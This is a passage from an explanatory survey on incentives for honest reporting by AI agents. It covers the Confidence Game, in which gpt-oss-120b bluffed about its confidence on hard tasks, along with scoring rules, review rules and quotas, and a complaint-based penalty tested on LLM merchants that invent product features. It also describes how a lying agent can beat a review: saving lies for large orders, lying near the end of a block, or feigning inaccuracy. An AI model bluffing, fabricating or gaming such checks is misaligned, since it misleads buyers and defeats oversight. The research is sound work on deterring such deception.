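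|---|---|---|---|---|
| High report, success | 70% | 80% | 66% | 77% |
| High report, failure | 70% | 80% | 26% | 42% |
| Low report, no delegation | 70% | 20% | 100% | 20% |

If the user expects truthful reports even from strategic agents, she takes a high report to mean an easy task. When the agent then fails, she blames bad luck, and her beliefs about its honesty and ability don't change. So a strategic agent with a hard task can report high, collect the fee and keep its reputation even if it fails. Admitting that the task was hard would lose it the fee and cut her belief in its ability from 50% to 20%. The strategic agent therefore bluffs, contrary to what she expected.

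The dishonest financial adviser had a similar reason to lie when his listeners expected no lies from him. But his listeners had only one belief to update, while the user here has separate beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability. These can move in opposite directions, as the right-hand side of the table shows. A low report convinces the user that the agent is honest but makes her think less of its ability. A success makes her think more of its ability but less of its honesty, because strategic agents report high more often than honest ones do.

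### When the agent inflates its confidence

How much the agent bluffs depends on whether its reputation can survive a failure. With the starting beliefs in the table, its reputation can't. If strategic agents always report high, one failure lowers the trust index from 3.3 to about 1, and the user stops delegating. An agent that puts more than 46% of its weight on the current fee will accept that risk and report high on every hard task.

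A more patient agent can't always bluff, because failures would lose it too much future business. But it can't stop bluffing either, because failures would then lose it none. In equilibrium it bluffs on 33% of hard tasks, which is just often enough that a failure leaves the user undecided about whether to trust it again. If the agent puts a quarter of its weight on the current fee, she excuses 61% of failures, and if it puts only 5% there, she excuses 94%. The agent bluffs equally often in both cases, so making it more patient makes the user more lenient without reducing bluffing.

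If the same user starts out 90% sure that the agent is honest, a failure lowers that belief only to 57%, and the trust index stays above 1.8. The strategic agent then bluffs on every hard task, no matter how patient it is. The user's willingness to excuse a failure protects honest agents, whose high reports end in failure 15% of the time, but it also removes the only penalty for bluffing.

Under-reporting is stranger, because an agent that says an easy task is hard normally just loses the fee. It gains only if the user prefers to delegate after a low report. She has reason to do that only if most agents are strategic and they report high more often on hard tasks than on easy ones. An agent with a hard task may then report high to be turned down, because the user never sees a failure on a task she didn't delegate. Arghal and colleagues show that such equilibria exist, but only if the user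 thinks the agent is less than 50% likely to be honest. Strategic agents must also bluff fairly often. If a quarter of agents are honest, the strategic ones must report high on at least a third of their hard tasks.

### A language model as the agent

To see what a real model would do, Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, in the agent's position. The prompt described the game, the user's current beliefs, and the model's true chance of success, either 85% or 15%, so the model could not misreport through ignorance. Before choosing a report, the model had to write down its expected earnings in each round from reporting high and from reporting low. They tested 25 combinations of beliefs at each of four weights on the current fee, with 20 trials of each kind of task in every case, for about 4,000 trials in all.

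The model reported high on 56% of the tasks it knew it would probably fail. It also reported high on 98% of easy tasks, so it almost never understated its chances, and the experiment could not test the theory of under-reporting.

These were lies in the ordinary sense, but the prompt encouraged them. It described the model as "STRATEGIC", stated that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, and instructed the model to maximise its total payoff. The 56% is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would lie without such instructions. The rate also depends on the prompt's wording. This prompt produced the least bluffing of the five that gave a usable rate, and the others produced between 62% and 86%.

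The next table compares the model's bluffing rate with the equilibrium rate, for beliefs at which the user would trust a high report.

| Effect of one failure | | 5% weight on current fee | 25% | 45% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User still trusts the agent | model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| | theory | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| User stops trusting the agent | model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
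| | theory | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |

The close match in the bottom rows is partly an accident of averaging. For individual combinations of beliefs, the theory predicts rates from 14% to 93% when the agent is patient, while the model's rates stayed between 52% and 62%. The model bluffed more once the current fee mattered enough, as the theory predicts when a failure would end the user's trust. But it reacted similarly when a failure would have done no harm.

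The model seems to have held back from bluffing more out of caution than honesty. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the payoffs the model wrote down implied only a 68% chance that she would. When the next fee was guaranteed, the model expected to receive less than half of that fee on average. When its own figures favoured one report, it chose the better-paying one 95% of the time. The model wrote those figures in the same answer as its report, so they may not show what drove the choice. If they do, a model that understood its users better would bluff more.

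### Real questions

A commercial agent has to estimate its own chances, so Arghal and colleagues asked the same model each of a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions twice, once plainly and once as part of the game. The results cover 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 different questions.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Correct answers | 73% | 67% |
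| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 10 points | 19 points |
| Extra confidence when right, compared with when wrong | 29 points | 14 points |
| Correct answers when confidence was 90% or more | 87% | 74% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from the model getting more questions wrong. Arghal and colleagues tried several changes to the prompt but could not explain why its accuracy fell. The fourth row is better evidence that incentives distorted the reports, because it compares right and wrong answers in the same setting. In the game, 56% of the model's reports were exactly 100%, so the user could not tell its safer answers from its riskier ones.

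The model was overconfident even when it had nothing to gain, so a buyer would see a mixture of honest error and exaggeration. When the model gave its plain answer with less than 60% confidence, it claimed at least 60% in the game 65% of the time, though this figure is based on only 111 questions.

### What the user loses

Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much a user would lose because of the measured bluffing. They define the gains from delegation as what she would earn with agents that always report honestly, minus what she would earn doing everything herself. A user who takes reports at face value loses 68% of these gains, averaged over the beliefs in the experiment.

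She could recover part of this loss, about 20% of the gains, by being more sceptical if she knew how common strategic agents are and how often they bluff. The other 71% of the loss, about 48% of the gains, would remain however well she understood the agents, because their reports no longer contain the information she needs.

Suppose a user has a single task, every agent is strategic, half of all tasks are easy, and the agents report as gpt-oss-120b did. A high report then means a 59.6% chance of success, just short of the 60% that makes delegation worthwhile. A user who knows this always does the task herself and gains nothing from delegation. A user who believes the reports does very slightly worse. Scepticism barely helps because the sceptical user still can't tell which of the confident agents have easy tasks.

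A larger share of able agents would reduce the damage. If all agents are strategic, a trusting user is better off than with no agent only if at least 64% of them are able. Even if all of them are able, she loses 36% of the gains.

Arghal and colleagues measured the model's behaviour only in the first round. For the second round, which accounts for about two thirds of the loss, they assumed that every strategic agent bluffs on all hard tasks. They also applied rates measured for an able agent to less able ones. When they tested a less able agent on part of the grid, using a different prompt, it bluffed 11 percentage points less. With the prompt that produced the most manipulation, however, the loss rises from 68% to 85%.

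### Experts who only want to look accurate

Even without the fee, an expert who cares only about seeming accurate usually won't tell the truth, as Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show in *Reputational cheap talk*. Their expert gets some private information about an event and makes a report, and an evaluator later compares the report with what happened. The expert has no stake in anyone's decision and wants only to be thought well informed.

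Suppose the carrier is on time in 90% of weeks, and the seller's agent has tracking data that are right 80% of the time about whether a delivery will be late. This week the data point to a delay, which raises the chance of one from 10% to 31%. The buyer would like to know this, but the delivery will still probably be on time, so an agent that maximizes its chance of being right says "on time". It says the same when the data point to an on-time delivery, so the buyer learns nothing. If the carrier were on time in only 70% of weeks, data pointing to a delay would make one more likely than not, and the agent could report the data truthfully.

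When information comes in finer gradations, Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that full truthfulness is impossible except in special cases. In several of their examples, experts who don't know their own ability shade their reports towards what everyone already expects, because an extreme forecast looks like the product of poor information. Experts who do know their ability exaggerate if the evaluator takes their forecasts at face value, since able experts tend to hold stronger views. Competition doesn't necessarily make experts more truthful, because if their errors are independent, caring about their rank can lead to the same reports as caring only about their own reputation.

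Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002), in *Professional Advice*, modeled an expert whose information varies continuously in strength. They found that in equilibrium she uses at most two messages and can still convey the direction of what she knows, but not its intensity. A seller's agent in that position could credibly say whether a delivery would come earlier or later than usual, but not how sure it was.

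A buyer can't assume that an agent with no fee at stake will report its confidence accurately. In the Confidence Game, the fee gives the agent a reason to report high confidence, and so does wanting to look able, because a low report suggests that the agent gets few easy tasks. The agent's only incentive not to overstate its confidence is its wish to look honest.

### Two rounds and a short-sighted user

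The game has only two rounds. Arghal and colleagues suggest treating the second as a stand-in for all later rounds, but they prove nothing about longer games. In the proof for the first round, a user who expects honesty learns nothing about the agent's type from a failure, so the agent's future business depends only on what it reports. For the agent to report honestly on both kinds of task, it would have to earn the same from either report, so admitting that a task is hard would have to bring in exactly enough future business to replace the lost fee. This can't happen in two rounds, because the admission makes the agent look less able. The paper also leaves out equilibria in which the user refuses to delegate in the second round even though both sides would gain from delegation. With those included, honest reporting can survive in the first round, but only where the agent earns the same whatever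 it reports.

The user is also short-sighted, in that she never delegates a task just to learn about the agent. A user who expects to work with the agent for years might delegate a task after a low report to test it, which would make it harder for the agent to hide its failures. But this probably wouldn't keep the agent honest, because as long as she expects truthful reports, she learns nothing about the agent from the outcome of a test that she hasn't already learned from the report.

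It would matter more if she could commit in advance. In the model, she decides each round based on what she believes at that point, so she can't punish a failure she thinks was bad luck. Suppose instead that she committed to dropping the agent if it failed after a high report and to accepting its next high report otherwise. With the experiment's numbers, a strategic agent would do best by reporting truthfully in the first round, provided it put between 13% and 46% of its weight on the current fee. This would hurt honest agents, because she would also drop the 15% of them whose easy tasks happened to fail.

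### Paying for accuracy

The agent's fee doesn't depend on whether it succeeds. If the user could change that, she could discourage bluffing without relying on reputation. Paying only for success wouldn't be enough, because an agent with a hard task would still earn 0.015 on average by bluffing and nothing by admitting the truth. The user would also have to fine the agent for failing, and a fine of 0.02 would be just enough to make bluffing on a hard task unprofitable. If the agent's chance of success could take any value, a fine of 0.15 would lead it to report high only when that chance was above 60%. This is the penalty Kalai and colleagues proposed for exam questions, with money in place of marks.

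For reports on a finer scale, the usual tool is a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by stating the probability it believes. One such rule charges the squared difference between the report and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that claims 85% when the true probability is 15% raises its expected charge by 0.7², or 0.49. If each unit of charge were worth 0.25 points, the agent would lose about 0.12 points on average by bluffing, more than the 0.10 fee that bluffing brings in.

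This only works if the user can score both reports, but after a low report she normally does the task herself, so there is no result to score. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier research in which some guarantees of truthfulness fail for this reason, or because the forecaster has a stake in the decision. The user could delegate a few tasks at random, whatever the agent said, so that every report had some chance of being scored. She would lose 0.45 on average for each hard task she delegated this way.

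Ottaviani and Sørensen note that payments could also restore truthfulness when an expert cares only about seeming able, and that the payments might cost less if they depended on the outcome. In either case, somebody must be able to collect money from an agent that fails, for example from a deposit.

Under a scoring rule, the user doesn't have to decide whether the agent lied, but honest agents are fined for their mistakes. On an easy task, fining the agent 0.15 for failure and paying its fee only for success would reduce an honest agent's average earnings from 0.10 to about 0.06. An honest agent that was overconfident, as gpt-oss-120b was even when asked plainly, would take on tasks it should have declined and pay the fine more often.

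## Review rules: counting false statements against an expected error rate

Fining an agent for every mistake costs honest agents money, but if the fine is too small, lying is profitable. A buyer therefore needs to know how much it must fine honest agents to deter dishonest ones.

### The price of deterrence

Suppose a lie earns the seller G more than an honest statement would. A lie gets a bad mark with probability c, the exposure rate. An honest statement gets one with probability

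b = ec + (1 − e)a,

where e is the honest error rate and a the false alarm rate. If each bad mark costs the seller V in lost business, lying adds V(c − b) to its expected losses. The smallest V that deters the lie is therefore G/(c − b). An honest agent, which gets a bad mark with probability b, then loses on average

bV = Gb/(c − b) = G/(l − 1)

on every claim, where l is the likelihood ratio c/b. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, derived this loss for partners who can't see each other's effort. If they react to each result as it arrives, the loss remains however patient they are.

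| e | c | a | l | Penalty per bad mark | Cost to an honest agent per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 20 | 1.05G | 0.05G |
| 30% | 100% | 0% | 3.3 | 1.43G | 0.43G |
| 5% | 30% | 5% | 4.8 | 4.21G | 0.26G |

If a lie is worth $200, the honest agent pays about $11 a claim in the top row, $86 in the middle row and $53 in the bottom row. The agents in the top and bottom rows are equally accurate, but the bottom one pays about five times as much because the buyer checks badly. About six in every 100 of its claims get a bad mark, and nearly five of those six are true.

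If there are no false alarms, the exposure rate doesn't affect the average penalty honest agents bear for a given level of deterrence. A buyer that discovers half as many falsehoods has to double the penalty to maintain deterrence, so honest agents are penalized half as often but twice as heavily. For the same reason, excusing a random share of false claims, as generous players do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, doesn't lower that average.

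The form of the penalty matters. Both sides lose if the buyer stops ordering for a while, whereas a fine paid to the buyer only moves money, and the buyer could return some of it through better prices.

### Judging claims in blocks

Pearce and colleagues also found that patient partners can cooperate more easily if they learn their results later. To see why, suppose the buyer looks at claims in pairs and penalises the seller only if both are false. An honest seller is penalised with probability b², and one lie raises this to cb. The penalty that deters the lie is G/(b(c − b)), so an honest seller again expects to lose G/(l − 1), but only once per pair, which halves the expected loss per claim.

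Longer blocks reduce it further, but the penalty soon becomes impractical. With an error rate of 30% and full exposure, the penalty rises from 1.4G for single claims to 4.8G for pairs and about 176G for blocks of five, an amount that few sellers have to lose over five claims.

A review rule avoids this by counting the false claims in a longer block and allowing a certain number. Radner (1981), in *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship*, showed that long relationships with a fixed end can come close to full cooperation if the parties ignore very small gains from cheating. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, removed the fixed end and worked out the rule in detail.

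In the later paper, an employer pays a worker the same amount in each of R periods, regardless of the outcome, and then counts the successes. If the count is no more than a margin B below the average for honest effort, a new review begins. If it falls further short, the two deal at arm's length for M periods before starting again. Radner makes B grow faster than the square root of R, which is the rate at which chance variation in the count grows, so an honest worker fails less often as reviews get longer. B also grows more slowly than R itself, so the margin becomes a smaller share of the work. M grows in proportion to R, because a worker might have shirked for the whole review.

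The same approach works for false claims. Suppose an honest seller errs 5% of the time, and the buyer discovers every falsehood and penalises any seller that makes more than ten false claims in a block of 100. An honest seller exceeds this limit in 1.1% of blocks. A seller that lies throughout gains 100G and is certain to be penalised, so the penalty must be about 101G to deter it. The honest seller therefore loses about 1.2G per block on average, or 0.012G per claim, less than a quarter of what it would lose if the buyer punished each falsehood separately. A single lie is also unprofitable, because it gains G but raises the chance of the penalty by 1.5 percentage points, an expected loss of about 1.5G.

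These figures assume that the seller doesn't know its count until the block ends, but keeping the count secret may not help much. In *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) compare rules based on results that only the employer or a mediator sees with rules based on public results. They find that the gains from secrecy are "small" as long as the results help to show which party deviated, meaning that the remaining inefficiency shrinks at the same rate under both kinds of rule as the players become more patient.

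### How many claims a review needs

A buyer may want to distinguish an agent that makes false claims 5% of the time from one that does so 10% of the time, with no more than a 5% risk of condemning the first or clearing the second. Using exact binomial probabilities, this takes about 300 checked claims, with a limit of 21 false ones. The usual normal approximation gives 290. Distinguishing 5% from 6% takes about 5,600 checked claims. At one a week, the easier comparison would take almost six years and the harder one more than a century, so in practice only a registry that pools many buyers' records could make the harder one.

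*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) reaches a similar result for a system that scores the sources a language model uses in a summary. The number of claims needed to make dishonest reporting unprofitable grows with the inverse square of the gap between the average scores of truthful and untruthful sources. By the paper's formula, a gap of 0.1 would require at least 2,400 claims to keep the possible gain from cheating below 1% of what the source has at stake, although the paper describes a moderately large number as sufficient.

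Even in a long review, an agent can tell some lies without being condemned. The next table shows the strictest limit on false statements that condemns at most 5% of honest agents with an error rate of 5%.

| Checked claims | False claims expected from an honest agent | Limit | Room for lies | Room as a share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 62 | 12 | 1.2% |
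| 10,000 | 500 | 536 | 36 | 0.4% |

A seller that decides in advance to tell four lies in 100 claims will stay within the limit about 65% of the time. A seller that can see its own count does better, since it can wait to see how many errors it makes and then tell as many lies as the limit still allows.

Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, studied the same problem in law. His examples include a taxpayer who leaves out some income and says he forgot it, and a driver whose headlight may have failed a minute ago. If the authorities meet such a person only once, they have to either punish some innocent people or encourage deliberate offences. If they meet repeatedly, Rubinstein shows that they can punish an offence only when the person's past offence rate exceeds the accident rate α by more than

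√(2kα(1 − α) ln ln t / t),

where t is the number of periods so far and k is any number above 1. With an accident rate of 5% and k just above 1, the margin is 3.8 percentage points after 100 periods and 0.46 after 10,000, close to the figures in the table. Rasmusen (2001), in notes on the paper, explains that after 1,000 periods even a small excess over the accident rate is good evidence of intent.

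The margin has to shrink at about the right speed. If it stayed fixed, a person could deliberately offend at a rate of half the margin and almost never be punished. With no margin, an innocent person would be punished repeatedly. Where the authorities miss some offences, Rubinstein multiplies the accident rate by the chance of discovery, so the expected rate for a seller's agent is ec.

In Rubinstein's model, people care only about their average payoff in the long run, so a shrinking share of offences matters no more to them than none. A buyer would still care, because 36 lies at $200 each bring the seller $7,200. Rubinstein also assumes that an accident benefits the offender as much as a deliberate offence does. Rasmusen notes that this assumption fits underpaid tax but not a case where the authorities punish someone for an act that never took place. It also fits a seller's agent that wins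 an order by mistakenly claiming 40 units, but not one that gets a bad mark because the carrier lost the goods.

### How a liar can beat the count

A count gives every false claim the same weight, so a seller can save its lies for the largest orders. Suppose ten claims in a block of 100 concern orders worth ten times as much as the others. With a limit of nine false claims, the seller has room for four lies and can tell all of them about large orders. The buyer can instead count ten points for a false claim about a large order and one point for any other. A limit of 24 points would then condemn just under 5% of honest sellers and leave room for only one lie about a large order and a few about small ones.

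Weighting makes the record noisier because a few large orders dominate it, so 100 claims weighted this way carry about as much information as 33 equally weighted ones. The arithmetic is still simple. Cho (1995), in *On the complexity of repeated principal agent games*, shows that for an agent with several projects, a linear score with a single threshold can achieve almost everything that more complicated rules can, at least when the players don't discount the future.

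The end of a block is another good time to lie. Radner observes that workers have no reason to make an effort for the rest of a review once they have met the quota or can no longer reach it. With a limit of ten, a seller's agent that has made five false claims out of 95 can lie in all of the last five and stay within the limit. An agent with eleven has already exceeded it, so it can lie in every remaining claim. Radner suggests giving workers a share of any successes above the quota and lengthening the penalty for those who fall further short. He thinks this would help but doesn't know whether it would produce the best possible rule.

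The buyer could instead use overlapping windows and always judge the latest 100 claims. A lie then stays in the count until the seller has made 100 more claims, and the count never resets on a set date. But an honest seller has to pass the test after every claim. With a limit of ten, its chance of failing at least once in the next 100 claims could be as high as 9%, compared with 1.1% for a single review, so the buyer would need a higher limit or a smaller penalty.

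A seller that fails a review can also start again under a new name. If the buyer waits until the end of a block of 100 claims to review them, the seller can lie in every one and gain 100G. A refundable deposit of that size would remove the profit, but if each lie gains $200, the deposit would be $20,000. If the buyer stops trading at the eleventh false claim, a deposit of 11G, or $2,200, is enough, provided the buyer detects false claims immediately. Honest newcomers usually get the deposit back, but some small firms might not be able to raise it.

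The hardest problem is an agent that makes fewer mistakes than the rule allows for. The limits in the table assume an error rate of 5%. If the seller's agent errs only 1% of the time, it has room for about eight lies in 100 claims and about 440 in 10,000. Collecting more claims won't solve this, because the share of lies it can hide never falls below 4%. Radner warns that his analysis would not generally hold if the agent learned something at the start that affected payoffs throughout the relationship. A seller's private knowledge of its agent's accuracy is information of this kind.

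If the buyer sets a separate limit for each agent based on its past errors, a seller has a reason to make its agent look inaccurate. The seller could introduce a few harmless mistakes while the buyer is estimating the error rate, then use the higher limit for profitable lies. Tests on questions where the seller has nothing to gain would help, but only if the agent performed as well as it could on them.

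Setting the same limit on false statements for every seller, based on the accuracy of good current models, would remove the reward for pretending to be inaccurate. It would also penalise honest sellers with worse models, so the record would reflect competence as well as honesty. This may be acceptable to a buyer that mainly wants accurate stock figures, and it gives sellers a reason to use better models. But it would be unfair to treat a failed review under this rule as proof of lying.

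### Errors that copies of one model share

All these sample sizes assume that errors are independent, which Radner describes as important to his own analysis. This assumption is doubtful for AI agents. Many sellers may use copies of the same language model, and if that model misreads a certain kind of stock file, every copy will probably misread it. Even a single seller's agent may repeat a mistake each time the same question comes up.

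Suppose that an agent's 100 claims fall into 20 groups of five, and the claims in each group are either all right or all wrong. The agent still errs in 5% of its claims on average. But three wrong groups produce 15 false claims, which exceeds the limit of ten, so the agent's chance of failing the review rises from 1.1% to 7.5%.

Weaker connections between claims can matter just as much in a large record. If every pair of claims has a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation of an honest agent's error share can't fall below about 2.2 percentage points, however many claims the buyer checks. The buyer could never reliably distinguish an error rate of 5% from 6%. A registry that judged 1,000 sellers separately might also condemn hundreds of honest ones in the same week because of one faulty model update.

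A buyer that knows which model each agent uses can compare the agents' errors to help tell mistakes from lies. If many copies of a model make the same false claim at about the same time, a fault in the model is more likely than a thousand separate decisions to lie. The buyer has more reason to suspect a seller if only that seller's copy says 40 while the others read similar files correctly. This comparison works less well for facts that only one seller has, and a developer or a group of sellers could defeat it by giving many agents the same dishonest instruction. The registry should also start a new count when an agent changes models, but a seller may then switch models just to clear its record.

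### Limiting how often an agent may make each claim

A review rule depends on someone finding out later which claims were false. A quota works without that information because it fixes how often an agent may make each claim, so using a profitable claim now means giving it up on another occasion.

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein 2005, published in *Econometrica* in 2007) gives an example with a buyer and a seller. The seller's cost is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and the buyer's value is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Each reports a figure to a mechanism, and they trade whenever the buyer's figure is higher, at a price halfway between the two.

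In a single deal with an honest buyer, a seller with a cost of 0.1 earns 0.25 on average if it tells the truth and 0.33 if it claims a cost of 0.5, so it lies. But suppose the two sides make many deals, and a quota requires each to report every figure in exactly a fifth of them. A seller that claims 0.5 when its cost is 0.1 then has to claim 0.1 in another deal, perhaps when its cost is 0.5. In that deal it would lose 0.15 on average instead of earning 0.09, so the lie gains it 0.08 in the first deal but leaves it 0.24 worse off in the second. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that, as the number of deals grows, both sides can do no better than to be about as truthful as the quota permits.

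A quota sometimes forces an honest agent to say something false. If a seller has a rival offer in 30% of weeks, and the quota requires it to report one in exactly 30 weeks out of 100, it will have to misreport three to four weeks on average. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the share of forced lies falls with the square root of the number of deals, much as the room for hidden lies does under a review rule. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refined version for a buyer and a seller in which the loss shrinks exponentially.

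An agent may also lie more often than the quota requires. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, correct the original proof on this point. Suppose a seller has three orders and must say "this week", "next week" and "next month" once each, but two orders will be ready this week and one next week. The seller could tell just one lie by saying "next month" about one of the early orders. But if that would lose a valuable customer, it may prefer to tell two lies, saying "next week" about that order and "next month" about the later one. Ball and colleagues prove that the share of lies still falls towards zero as the number of deals grows.

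Quotas suit claims that a buyer can't check and that recur often at a known rate, such as a seller's claims about its costs or how urgently it needs a sale. An agent that honestly hallucinates a reason for urgency uses up one of the claims its quota allows but faces no other penalty. Quotas are a poor fit for claims about stock, because the number of units directly affects the buyer's own payoff. Jackson and Sonnenschein note that a nearly truthful equilibrium still exists in such cases, but others may be far from truthful. The rate also has to be correct, because if demand rises in December, a quota based on the rest of the year will force honest sellers to deny that they are busy.

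Quotas are also a problem when sellers can decline individual deals. A seller whose costs happened to be high in every deal would lose money by reporting low costs as often as the quota required, so Jackson and Sonnenschein let it withdraw from the whole set of deals. They do not let it withdraw from individual deals, because it could then lie selectively and drop the trades that its lies had made unprofitable. An ordinary seller's agent can usually do this, since it can decline any order.

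The buyer can also apply the quota to its own decisions. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) studies a decision-maker that commits to how often it will take each action, whatever information a persuader provides. It shows that such rules are optimal even when the decision-maker doesn't know what the persuader wants or what information it can produce. A buyer's agent could commit to placing 30 rush orders in every 100 weeks. A seller could no longer get more rush orders by exaggerating, but it could still influence when they came. The buyer would also have to place all 30, even if only 20 were worth placing.

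## A penalty rule for AI merchants based on customer complaints

A review rule requires checking merchants' claims, but an online marketplace with thousands of merchants can rarely do that and mostly has to rely on complaints. Some misled buyers never complain, and some buyers complain without good reason. In a July 2026 preprint, Yang and colleagues designed a penalty for AI merchants that depends only on the complaint rate, and tested it in simulated markets.

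### Merchants that invent product features

The markets used real catalogues covering 3,350 brands and 793,678 products. Each merchant was a language model selling one brand. It received some of a product's recorded attributes, such as materials and certifications, and rivals' listings, then wrote its own listing. The fabrication rate is the share of a merchant's added claims that the product's full record didn't support.

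The four models fabricated attributes at rates of 63% to 80% even when instructed to list only genuine ones. Yang and colleagues also tried other wordings, including a polite request, an appeal to ethics and a checklist. When the prompt said that the merchant's only objective was to beat its competitors, the rates with an honesty instruction ranged from 43% to 93%, compared with 82% to 99% without one. A warning about complaints and loss of reputation lowered the rates most, mainly for GPT-4.1-mini (to 48%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (to 43%). Fabrication was rare among merchants whose products differed from everyone else's and far more common when many merchants sold the same goods.

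These rates don't measure how often the merchants lied. If a merchant adds "waterproof" to a jacket whose record doesn't mention water, it may be lying, guessing or hallucinating, and the jacket may even be waterproof. The prompts also gave conflicting instructions. One of them told merchants to "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could reasonably apply to the instruction to be honest.

However, when language-model buyers chose between an honest listing and the same listing with one invented feature, all four models usually picked the one with the invented feature. One did so 80% of the time, and the other three at least 95% of the time. An honest merchant in such a market loses sales unless something deters fabrication.

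### The penalty, term by term

Each merchant has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which it sees as a star rating. After every round the platform lowers r by

penalty = s(1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ),

and between penalties r gradually recovers. D is the merchant's complaint rate, s sets the overall strength of the penalty, and λ determines how much more severe it is for merchants with good reputations.

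The remaining term, τ, is the deadband, the complaint rate below which there is no penalty. Engineers use the word for a range of inputs that a controller ignores so that it doesn't keep switching on and off. Here the platform sets

τ = p_false(1 + m),

where p_false is the chance that a satisfied buyer complains and m is a safety margin. In the paper's base case p_false is 5%. With a margin of 50%, chosen here for illustration, τ is 7.5%.

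As in a review rule, the margin allows for chance. An honest merchant with 200 orders a round and a true complaint rate of 5% would receive complaints on more than 7.5% of orders in about 4% of rounds. With only 50 orders a round, this would happen in 24% of rounds, so small merchants need a wider margin or a longer counting period.

The penalty rises with reputation because Yang and colleagues assume that lies by trusted merchants are harder to detect through complaints. They calculate that a flat penalty would deter the most trusted merchants 4.6 times less than it should. Setting λ to about 3.6 corrects this, since 1 + λr is then about 4.6 when r is 1. If s is 1 and complaints reach 12%, 4.5 percentage points above the deadband, a reputation of 0.9 would fall to about 0.71 and one of 0.3 to about 0.21.

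Real marketplaces have similar allowances. Amazon's *Order defect rate*, a page of rules for US sellers, requires them to keep defective orders below 1% of the total over 60 days. An order counts as defective if it leads to a one- or two-star rating, certain refund claims or a chargeback over poor service. A seller above 1% may lose selling privileges, though some sellers at risk can avoid this by passing a five-question quiz. Under Yang and colleagues' rule, by contrast, the penalty starts at zero and grows with each complaint above the limit, so a merchant that has already exceeded the limit still has a reason to avoid more complaints.

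### What the rule costs honest merchants

Yang and colleagues compared their rule with five other penalties in markets of 30 merchants over five rounds. They ran 30 random draws of the market and repeated the comparison with four models: Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how much of its sales an honest merchant kept.

| Rule | Honest merchant's sales |
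|---|---|
| Penalty with deadband | 100% |
| Beta reputation | 96% |
| Moving average | 96% |
| Cumulative sum | 96% |
| Flat penalty without deadband | 91% |
| Same penalty as the first row, deadband removed | 89% |

The last row is probably the worst because, without the deadband, the severity factor multiplies even baseless complaints, and it multiplies them most for the merchants with the best reputations.

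Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed the score in the second row. If a merchant has had g good reports and b bad ones, its score is

(g + 1)/(g + b + 2),

which is the mean of a beta distribution, a standard way of estimating an unknown probability from counts. Seven good reports and one bad one give a score of 0.8. An honest merchant that draws complaints from 5% of its customers will end up at about 0.95 and stay there, so it always pays something for other people's mistakes. The score also reacts slowly to a merchant that turns dishonest. After 1,000 good reports, ten bad ones in a row reduce it only to 0.99.

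Jøsang and Ismail's answer to the second problem is a forgetting factor, which shrinks the weight of every old report each time a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.99, the same ten bad reports would lower the score to about 0.90. A moving average works in much the same way. In the version that *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) uses to model trust in a sender, the new score is

(1 − ρ) × old score + ρ × latest result,

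where ρ controls how fast trust changes. A detected misrepresentation counts as 0, and an undetected one leaves the score alone. Yang and colleagues count it against the moving average that a former liar can recover its reputation. For a merchant whose bad reports came from a faulty model that it has since replaced, this would be an advantage.

The cumulative sum comes from factory quality control, where it detects small, lasting changes. It adds up the amount by which complaints exceed an allowance and triggers a penalty once the total passes a threshold. With an allowance of 6% and a threshold of 10 points, a merchant whose complaint rate is 9% adds 3 points a round and isn't penalised until the fourth round, which is late in a five-round market.

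The new rule also had the best overall results with all four models. Yang and colleagues measured these by adding the share of buyers who relied on a fabricated claim to the damage done to honest merchants, so a platform that gave more weight to one than the other might rank the rules differently. Honest merchants lost nothing, which is unsurprising because the simulated platform set the deadband using the true rate of baseless complaints. A real platform would have to estimate that rate, a problem Yang and colleagues leave to future work.

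### Why the merchants changed their behaviour

The penalty protects some buyers even if a merchant keeps fabricating, because fewer people buy from a merchant with a poor rating. But merchants hardly changed their listings without further help, even though each could see its own rating and sales fall.

Yang and colleagues therefore added a short note to the merchant's prompt after any round in which its reputation fell. The note said that the merchant's latest change was hurting it and added, "Reverse that specific change this round." A second version kept a similar warning in the prompt for the rest of the run.

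To measure the note's effect, they compared merchants in four conditions over six rounds. One group had neither a penalty nor a note. Two groups received a bland note about organization and wording whenever the real note would have appeared, and one of these groups also faced the penalty. The last group had both the penalty and the real note. The bland note changed fabrication by no more than 4 percentage points, and adding the penalty had almost no further effect. With the penalty and the lasting version of the real note, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 points in the two open models and by 17 and 34 points in the two commercial ones. With the shorter-lived note, merchants resumed fabricating whenever their ratings recovered.

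Explaining the rule in advance worked less well than the note. Merchants whose prompt always included a warning that unsupported claims lead to complaints and lost sales still fabricated about half of what they added, compared with 6% to 31% for merchants with the note. Yang and colleagues conclude that merchants restrain themselves out of self-interest once they have experienced the consequences. This may credit the merchants with too much reasoning of their own. The note never mentions honesty, but it includes the cause of the loss and what to do about it, which a self-interested merchant would otherwise have mostly had to work out for itself.

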